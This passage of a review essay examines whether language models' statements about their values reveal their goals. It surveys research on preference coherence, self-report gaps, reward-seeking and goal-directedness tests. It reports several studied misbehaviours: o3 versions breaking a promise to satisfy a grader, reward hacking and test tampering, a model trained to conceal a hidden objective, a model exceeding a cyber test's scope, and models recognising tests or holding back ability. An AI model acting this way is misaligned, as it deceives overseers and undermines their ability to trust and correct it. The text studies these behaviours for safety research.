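Here *e*₁ is the list for the first possible token and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave it, and so on. If the model gave a probability of 0.6 to "add" and 0.4 to "multiply", its next input would be six tenths of the list for "add" plus four tenths of the list for "multiply". In theory, it could then explore both options at the same time.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with 32 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

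| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 |

Soft thinking made all three models worse. To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared QwQ-32B's predictions after a blend of tokens with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the blend was nearly identical to the one after the most likely token and usually very different from the one after the second most likely. The model seemed to process both options in its first few layers, but the less likely one then faded. As a result, the model behaved almost as if it had picked the most likely token every time, which tends to produce repetitive reasoning.

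Adding randomness to the blends solved much of this problem, and scores rose above those for an ordinary chain of thought. So a model can reason without choosing a single word at each step, and may reason better that way. But every blend still consists of tokens from the vocabulary, and the three models had learned to reason by reading and writing ordinary tokens. Their initial failure is weak evidence of how well a model could reason if developers trained it from the start to pass activations back to itself.

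Such a model would be harder to check, because its chain of thought would be a series of lists of numbers that nobody could read directly. Nanda warns that methods like the J-space readout might also stop working after a lot of this kind of training, because the internal patterns could lose their connection to human words.

### Does longer writing mean more thinking?

Researchers can also compare the length of a model's chain of thought with human effort. Fedorenko's group found that models wrote more on problems that took people longer. Some critics doubt that this shows a similar process in models and people, and others doubt that length is a good measure of thinking. Arthur adds that in formal logic, a model might recognise that a kind of problem is usually hard and write more for that reason, without doing more of the reasoning that makes it hard for people.

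Arthur therefore used abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but you can't tell that, or how hard the choice is, from the form of the item.

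Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 items. Longer items take more time to read, so Arthur adjusted for length before comparing people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. At the highest correlation, human response times and the length of the model's reasoning shared only about 30 per cent of the variation left after this adjustment. Averaging over repeated runs raised the correlation, for instance from 0.41 to 0.55 in GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that chance variation in single runs makes the link look weaker than it is.

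People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 83 per cent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but 48 per cent of the time on those it got wrong. This may be partly because some items were ambiguous or had questionable official answers.

When Arthur told DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model, to think step by step, it also wrote more on the items that took people longer. Its correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The link between length and human effort may therefore come more from the items themselves than from training in reasoning, since a story with more possibilities gives anyone more to write about. Length could also track difficulty if a model used its extra tokens only as additional computing time, so we can't tell from these correlations whether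 the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

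## Does what a model says about its values show what its goals are?

A chatbot will usually say that it values honesty if asked. Like fluent prose, this answer is weak evidence of a quality if a model without that quality is nearly as likely to produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliably honest model says "I value honesty" 98 per cent of the time, and a model trained only to say so does it 95 per cent of the time. The honest model is about 1.03 times as likely to give the answer, so hearing it should raise a 50 per cent belief that the model is honest to only about 51 per cent.

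Asking the model again hardly helps, because the same training produces every answer, so the answers aren't independent. If they were, ten such answers would raise the probability to 58 per cent.

A choice that requires a model to give something up can show much more about its goals than what it says about its values. Suppose a model can finish a task only by hiding a mistake. An honest model would admit the mistake 90 per cent of the time, and a model that isn't honest would do so 30 per cent of the time. If we thought the model was 50 per cent likely to be honest, an admission would raise that to 75 per cent. The patient E.V.R., who gave sensible answers about how to live but made ruinous choices, shows why it also makes sense to judge people more by what they do than by what they say.

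Researchers need experiments to find the real percentages, but they first need to be clear about what it would mean for a language model to have a goal.

### What could count as a goal in a language model

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The underlying network has learned from the writing of countless people and can continue a text in any of their voices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) summarise the idea as the claim that a model is a superposition of a vast number of possible characters, with no single stable identity. On this view, a model says "I value honesty" because the helpful assistant it is playing would say so. The statement may still predict what the assistant does next, but a different prompt can lead the model to play a different character.

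Jacob Andreas has argued that predicting text involves modelling the people who wrote it. For example, a model can better predict the rest of a half-finished letter from a car dealer if it infers that the dealer wants to sell the car. A model can therefore represent goals in great detail without pursuing any of them, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

However, further training may give one character a special status. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared a Claude model before and after its training as an assistant. Both versions read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and was no longer in pain. At that point in the message, the trained model's J-space already contained "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the earlier model's contained words such as "pain"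 and "feels". When the trained model played one of 40 other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in its J-space as its turn began. The trained model seems to treat the assistant as its default character and the others as departures from it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that doesn't depend on what is inside the system. It uses what he called the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. If this works well, and better than simpler descriptions, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters for prediction. The definition of a goal as an outcome that behaviour keeps bringing about is close to this, and it allows a character to have a goal as long as the character keeps appearing.

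### Do models have consistent preferences?

If a model has stable values, its preferences should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that could account for the choices. Because models don't always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is:

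*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1.41 and the model should choose the first about 92 per cent of the time.

Such scores described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. No ranking can reproduce a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle. The largest models picked their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

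Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference when asked directly. But nearly all these choices were themselves statements, since choosing an option didn't make it happen. The finding is therefore mostly that a model's statements about specific choices agree with one another, even though they can contradict its general claims about itself.

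Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether the preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. They took outcomes from the same list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a peace treaty that both sides ignore to one that both sides keep. They compared every version in 100 ladders with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

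On average, the models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons. When they saw two rungs of a ladder together, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time, so they weren't confused about the ladders. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 41 per cent without reasoning first and 59 per cent with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54 and 74.

The standard is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, and 77 per cent of the comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend. But it is also lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, since its choices never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80 per cent, but its average choices hardly changed from the bottom rung to the top. The results are stronger evidence against models having a precise ranking of all outcomes than against their having any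 preferences at all.

The inconsistencies are partly systematic. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around one ranking couldn't explain such patterns, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For many models, a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better.

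We would expect this inconsistency if a model sometimes answers as one character and sometimes as another, and Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament. However, the models were also inconsistent about which of two cities has more people, a question with a right answer. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from a general difficulty with comparisons rather than from competing values.

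Other researchers varied how they questioned models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys of models' cultural values and warned that the results may reflect the survey's design. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models often chose a different patient for a transplant after the researchers shuffled the questions or swapped the patients' positions, but these changes had no clear effect on how the models prioritized patients' characteristics overall. So a single answer can be a poor guide to a model's tendency, even when that tendency is fairly stable across many answers.

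### Comparing words with deeds

Economists distinguish what people say they want (their stated preferences) from what their choices show they want (their revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

Perhaps the most direct comparison is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Earlier researchers had given models personality tests written for people, which might not suit them. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and asked each model the questions 30 times. The answers were consistent and could be grouped into five traits. Then 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the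 models' behaviour.

The average correlation between models' reports about themselves and people's ratings of them was 0.09, so one accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other. After allowing for unreliable ratings, the correlation was still near zero for every trait except wordiness, where it was 0.40. For responsiveness, one of the other four traits, the models' reports agreed better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18), which is a reason not to use one model's opinion to confirm another's account of itself.

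*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their behavior more directly, by building scenarios from the questionnaire statements themselves. Across 25 models and four traits, the self-reports still predicted behavior poorly. Some mismatches are reasonable, though. A model may say that it encourages people to consider the other side, but advise against doing so when the other side's opinion is harmful.

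*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values endorsed were only weakly related to the values expressed in decisions. If such a gap proved that a model lacks values, it would prove the same of people.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They compared these rankings with the ones implied by the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose a value in every pair, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also say that the values were equal or that it depended, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the choices it still made reflected stronger preferences. But when models could also decline to choose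 in the dilemmas, many almost always declined, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues also reminded the models of their own rankings before giving them the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring their decisions closer to what they had said, and it made the Claude models less consistent. If a model's stated ranking described the priorities behind its decisions, reminding the model of it should at least not have made it less consistent.

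In most of these studies, the actions are hypothetical. A model that reads about a trolley and says it would pull the lever is still only stating what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Gu, Wang and Han's experiment. Its researchers had 20 models choose among real tasks and then do the ones they chose.

The models had clear preferences, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent ones, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain this, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks.

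The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. By the study's estimates, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time. The models might still answer such questions honestly when they have no choice, so this doesn't show that they lie. But a model that says only "I value honesty" leaves out that it prefers to avoid having to give honest bad news, which users would want to know. The exact figure is uncertain because the models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels.

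### When the grader and the developer disagree

The best evidence about goals comes from situations where two goals lead to different actions. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these goals by changing what a model believed about its grader.

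They worked with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

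gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate when users want them)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference generalized it to others. Without that conflict, a model might have used double quotes to match what it predicted users wanted.

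Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything they read.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

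Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

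| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The copies made the same promise whether or not they later kept it, so the promise was no evidence of what they would do. Their behaviour could also mislead, because someone who tested only the late copy that kept its promise 91 per cent of the time might have concluded that it cared about promises. The comparison shows that its promise-keeping depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

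By the definition used here, the late version had something like a goal in these tests, because its behaviour kept earning the grader's approval when the way to earn it changed from finishing the task to being honest. It broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents didn't create its willingness to break it.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI's safety training might have changed the result, and training on the documents could have affected more than the beliefs they described. Those side effects are less likely to explain why the gap grew from the early to the late versions, since both were trained on the same documents.

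### When words and conduct change together

The studies so far suggest that what a model says about its values can differ from how it acts. But a language model produces both its statements and its actions with the same parameters, so training that changes one may change the other. Gurnee and colleagues used this to improve a model's behavior without training that behavior directly.

Counterfactual reflection training teaches a model what it would say if someone asked it to reflect. Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5's training and stopped the model partway through. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as cheating to make a failing test pass. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude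 should behave, and had it apply them to the situation. Finally, they trained the model to give that answer without seeing the principles.

The researchers then gave the model two tests without asking it to reflect. In one, it had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. In the other, it played a professional with a secret instruction to mislead clients, such as a medical consultant told to promote traditional remedies over proven ones. Another language model graded its answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The researchers then removed the J-space patterns for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", and repeated the tests.

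| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, patterns removed | After training, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the fake bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret instruction to mislead | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest in both tests. In the first, removing the patterns undid most of the improvement but had no effect on the untrained model. Learning to talk about honesty had evidently put ideas into the J-space that influenced the model's behavior when nobody asked about honesty. In the second, removing the patterns undid only part of the improvement, so some of it came from elsewhere.

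This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's moral talk is always separate from its conduct. The evidence is limited because both tests grade what the model writes to someone, and honest writing is close to what the training taught. The first test doesn't show whether the model would have planted a fake bug itself, and the experiment doesn't show that statements are reliable in models that haven't had this training. It could still help explain why questionnaires predict so little. Working out what honesty requires in a task may lead a model to apply the idea to that task, whereas rating its own honesty on a scale need not.

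Bad training also affects behavior beyond what was trained. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues build on, trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for solving such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ordinary requests for code, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space as it began to answer. These words appeared even in a version that had only been trained on the documents and hadn't yet been rewarded for cheating.

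Højmark and colleagues found a similar spread in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it on programming tasks. Before this training, the model's choice between two harmless ways of writing a list shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points. Afterwards, it shifted by 86. The documents about the grader didn't mention tampering with tests, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to do that. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

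If conduct spreads like this, one piece of bad behaviour is evidence about how a model will act elsewhere. Good behaviour does not always carry over to other settings. After safety training, MacDiarmid's model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on programming tasks. The training had improved its conversation more than its work as an agent, which made its conversation a worse guide to its conduct.

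Developers can also deliberately separate what a model says about its goals from the goals it pursues. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in the systems that score chatbots' answers and hides that it does so. For such a model, denying that it has a hidden objective is part of pursuing it. The model replicates an earlier one that tends to add chocolate to banana bread, because one of the supposed flaws is that the scoring systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the earlier model's J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23.

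### When text is the action

Words and deeds are less distinct in a language model than in a person. o3 made its promise not to use the file-editing tool by writing a sentence, and broke it by writing a command. The same network produced both, one token at a time, and they differ only in that another program carried out the command and changed a file.

Text can be good evidence about a model's goals when it has an effect and rules out alternatives. An agent can delete a database, pay an invoice or email a journalist by writing a line or two. A person's words can do this too, as when someone says "I resign" to an employer. But writing "I value honesty" changes nothing, so a model can write it whatever else it goes on to do.

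A model's words can still affect its later actions, because everything it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, naming the option it had not preferred. In 88 per cent of cases, it went on to argue for that option, much as people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. When the opening they wrote contained a factual error or misstated somebody else's preference, the model defended it only 3 per cent of the time.

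"BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space just after the unwanted choice, so the model seems to have registered a conflict that it didn't express. A reader who saw only the argument would have no reason to doubt that the model meant it. An agent could follow a stray sentence about what it wants with a command instead of an argument, and the sentence might then influence what it does.

### When a statement is informative

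A statement is good evidence of a goal when a model without that goal would be unlikely to make it. Admissions often meet this condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has faked a result, that a model that has faked one admits it 40 per cent of the time, and that a model that hasn't confesses 1 per cent of the time. A confession then raises the probability of faking to 98 per cent. A denial is much weaker evidence and lowers it only to 38 per cent, because a model that has faked a result still denies it 60 per cent of the time.

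The same asymmetry applies to a chain of thought. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues describe a user asking a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. Its written reasoning explains this strange answer. But in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. So a model may be trying to satisfy the grader even when its chain of thought doesn't mention the grader.

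A model's statements about its values also seem more useful when they concern something specific and easy to observe, such as wordiness, and when the model is free to say it has no preference. Researchers can measure how useful a type of statement is by collecting it from many models, observing what those models do, and working out how often the models that make it act accordingly. They can then use this record to judge the same statement from a new model. But the record is a reliable guide only while the statement is a by-product of training. If developers start rewarding models for making it, models that lack the value will learn to make it too, and it will become weaker evidence.

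## How should tests separate skill with language from goals and agency?

Neuropsychologists have long had to check whether a test requires abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. G.S. would probably have failed a logic test made up of written syllogisms, and the tester might have concluded that he couldn't reason. A verbal test can also miss a fluent patient's impairment. E.V.R. gave sensible answers to social problems, so anyone who relied on those answers would have missed what was wrong with him. A good test doesn't require the ability it is meant to exclude, and nobody can pass it with that ability alone.

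Tests of language models can't easily meet either condition, because the models read their instructions and mostly act by writing text. Researchers can rarely remove language from a test, but they can hold it constant while changing something else.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person is able to do, from performance, which is what the person does on a particular occasion. Performance can fall short of competence because a task has incidental demands, or requirements unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, toddlers who fail a simple test of inference may be able to draw the inference but unable to keep the task in mind.

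Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took care to remove such demands. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, find its way to a goal square in a maze written as text. Each square took up exactly one token, because a model can misread a grid if its tokens don't line up with the squares. The model also saw the whole maze at every step. When models could see only part of a maze, even leading ones went back and forth over the same ground, and an observer could mistake that confusion for a lack of interest in the goal.

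A system can do poorly on a test of goals because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. A weak chess player who wants to win and a strong one who is losing on purpose may both lose in 30 moves. An observer who knows how well each can play will judge the losses differently, so a test of goals needs a separate measure of skill.

### Changing the wording and the stakes separately

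Suppose a company uses a language model to manage its files, and somebody asks it to clear an archive folder. The request is either formal ("Please empty the archive folder before tonight") or casual ("hey can u empty the archive folder b4 tonight"). An index file lists the number of other copies of the folder as either 2 or 0. The testers record whether the model deletes the folder without checking with anyone.

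This gives four conditions. Switching between the formal and the casual request changes the wording and keeps the stakes. Switching the number in the index changes the stakes and keeps the wording, apart from one digit. If *P* is the probability of deletion, the testers can calculate:

wording sensitivity = average size of the change in *P* when only the wording changes

goal sensitivity = average of *P*(two other copies) − *P*(no other copies), with the wording held the same

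The second measure keeps its sign, because a model that deletes more often when the folder is irreplaceable would have a very different problem from one that ignores the index. The table gives invented results for two models. When asked about their values, both say they would never destroy a company's only copy of anything without permission.

| Request | Other copies | Model A deletes | Model B deletes |
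|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 2 | 92% | 30% |
| Formal | 0 | 6% | 25% |
| Casual | 2 | 88% | 90% |
| Casual | 0 | 10% | 85% |

Model A has a wording sensitivity of 4 points and a goal sensitivity of 82, while Model B has a wording sensitivity of 60 and a goal sensitivity of 5. Their overall deletion rates are still fairly close, at 49 and 57.5 per cent. A tester who used only formal requests about irreplaceable folders would have concluded that both models are usually careful.

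If the testers ran each condition 100 times, the margin of error on model B's goal sensitivity is about 8 points, so its true value could be zero. Model A's wording sensitivity is also close to what chance would produce. Because the measure ignores the direction of each change, a model that didn't respond to wording at all would still score about 3 points by chance. More runs would narrow these margins, but only for this folder scenario. To show that a model has a goal, the testers would also need many other scenarios.

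Model B may have ignored the stakes because it didn't understand them. The testers can check by asking it, in separate runs, how many other copies there are. A wrong answer would point to a lack of skill. A right answer would make that explanation less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since answering a direct question is easier than noticing the number unprompted.

The wordings also need checking, because a rewording can change more than style. "Empty the folder now, we're about to lose the server" gives the model a reason to hurry. People who don't know the purpose of the test could read both versions and say whether a sensible employee would treat them differently.

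High goal sensitivity doesn't identify the goal either. Model A might be protecting the data, avoiding blame or doing what it expects a grader to reward. To distinguish these goals, testers need conditions where they lead to different actions, such as one where nobody could trace the deletion. Højmark and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3 by reversing what it believed about its grader, and the gap they measured is a goal sensitivity for pleasing the grader.

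### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

To design a two-by-two test, researchers must first guess which stakes matter. A more general approach is to measure how well any proposed goal predicts what a system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula for measuring this.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score it, they take the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and adjust how reliably it acts on that wish until the predictions fit as well as possible. They then compare these predictions with blind guessing:

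score = average of log *p*(the move the mouse made) − log(1 / number of possible moves)

Here *p* is the probability of the move under the best-fitting hypothesis. For this mouse, the score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the formula measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese and not whether the mouse likes it.

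Goals that are easy to achieve produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, and gradually enlarged the target area from one square. The agents behaved as well as possible each time, but their scores fell because more ways of moving would have reached the target. A test of honesty has the same weakness if a model can pass it without giving anything up.

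The researchers also used the method to search for the goal that best fitted the agents' movements. The scores then stayed high even with a large target area, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of it, and this narrower goal explained their movements better than the one the researchers had set. One could hope that the method would also find the goal of a language model that pursues something narrower than its developers intended. So far, however, it has worked only in small simulations, and the researchers expect the calculation to become impractical in complicated settings.

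The formula's score also depends on which outcome the testers choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative, because any system that always does the same thing is perfectly goal-directed towards doing that thing. A model that writes "I value honesty" every time would get a perfect score for writing it. Testers need to measure an outcome outside the text, such as whether a folder is deleted. If they leave out the outcome the system is really pursuing, its score can be misleadingly low. The score can also change when conditions do, and two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

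### Does the model use the abilities it has?

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell or little appetite. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model uses:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

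*R* is the model's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by a random amount. The researchers estimated *R*\* by asking the model to find the height of a single block in a separate task, then simulating the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size.

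In an invented example, random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17.3, and the model builds one of 16.6. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choices, 1.6, divided by the possible gain, 2.3, or about 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

Most of the eight models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, didn't use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't account for the decline.

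More skilled models were also not always more goal-directed. No model was perfect at planning two equal towers and then building them despite random interference, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly all of their ability. GPT-4o was almost flawless at building towers to a given plan but did no better than the other models on the full task, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness.

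The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, including one in which the tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects something about the model, not only the task. The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its ability.

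The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, the testers will underestimate *R*\* and the model will seem more goal-directed than it is. This might happen by accident or because the model hides an ability, which is a greater concern in safety tests than in a block game. Everitt and colleagues also measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring. Its low score would then reflect a conflict between two goals rather than a lack of goals.

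### What an outcome score leaves out

Many tests of agents record only whether the agent finished the task, and the maze experiments show how much this can miss. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time, which is good evidence that it could pursue a means to an end. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, so an outcome score would hardly change. But it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

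In a harder maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key (71 per cent against 76). The key evidently attracted the model. Collecting it may have been a minor goal, or the model may just have learned from text to associate keys with puzzles. It would be hard to tell which from the model's movements alone.

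With more dangerous tasks, how an agent succeeds can matter more than whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

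A score for retrieving the data wouldn't distinguish these nine runs from the others. Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. The incident also shows why high goal-directedness isn't always a merit. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles limit it, for example by allowing people to pursue money but not through fraud. Testers can include such limits by recording what changed besides the target.

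### Changing the format or the language

If a model is pursuing a goal, superficial changes to the task shouldn't affect its performance much. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their mazes, exchanged their rows and columns, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. The model did perform worse on larger mazes and mazes with more walls. It was therefore responding to the difficulty of the route and not to how the mazes looked.

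Testers could apply the same idea to languages by giving the request about the archive folder in English, Spanish and Swahili. A model that protects irreplaceable files only in English has probably learned a habit tied to English phrases. But it may also delete the files in Swahili because it reads Swahili badly, so testers would have to check that it understands the index in each language. If it does and still deletes the files, they can rule out the simplest skill-based explanation, that it couldn't understand the index.

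Consistency is only weak evidence that a model's goal is good. A model that always does what the grader wants could behave the same way in every language. A model that deletes everything it is asked to delete would also be consistent, and only changing the stakes would reveal the problem.

### When a model recognises the test

A changed digit in an index affects the stakes only if the model believes the folder is real. If it suspects a test, it may behave as it thinks the testers want. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *a* its rate of misconduct when it thinks it is in a test, and *b* its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The testers will then observe:

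observed rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. The testers will observe misconduct in 2 per cent of runs, a tenth of the rate that matters. Running the test thousands of times would make the 2 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20 per cent.

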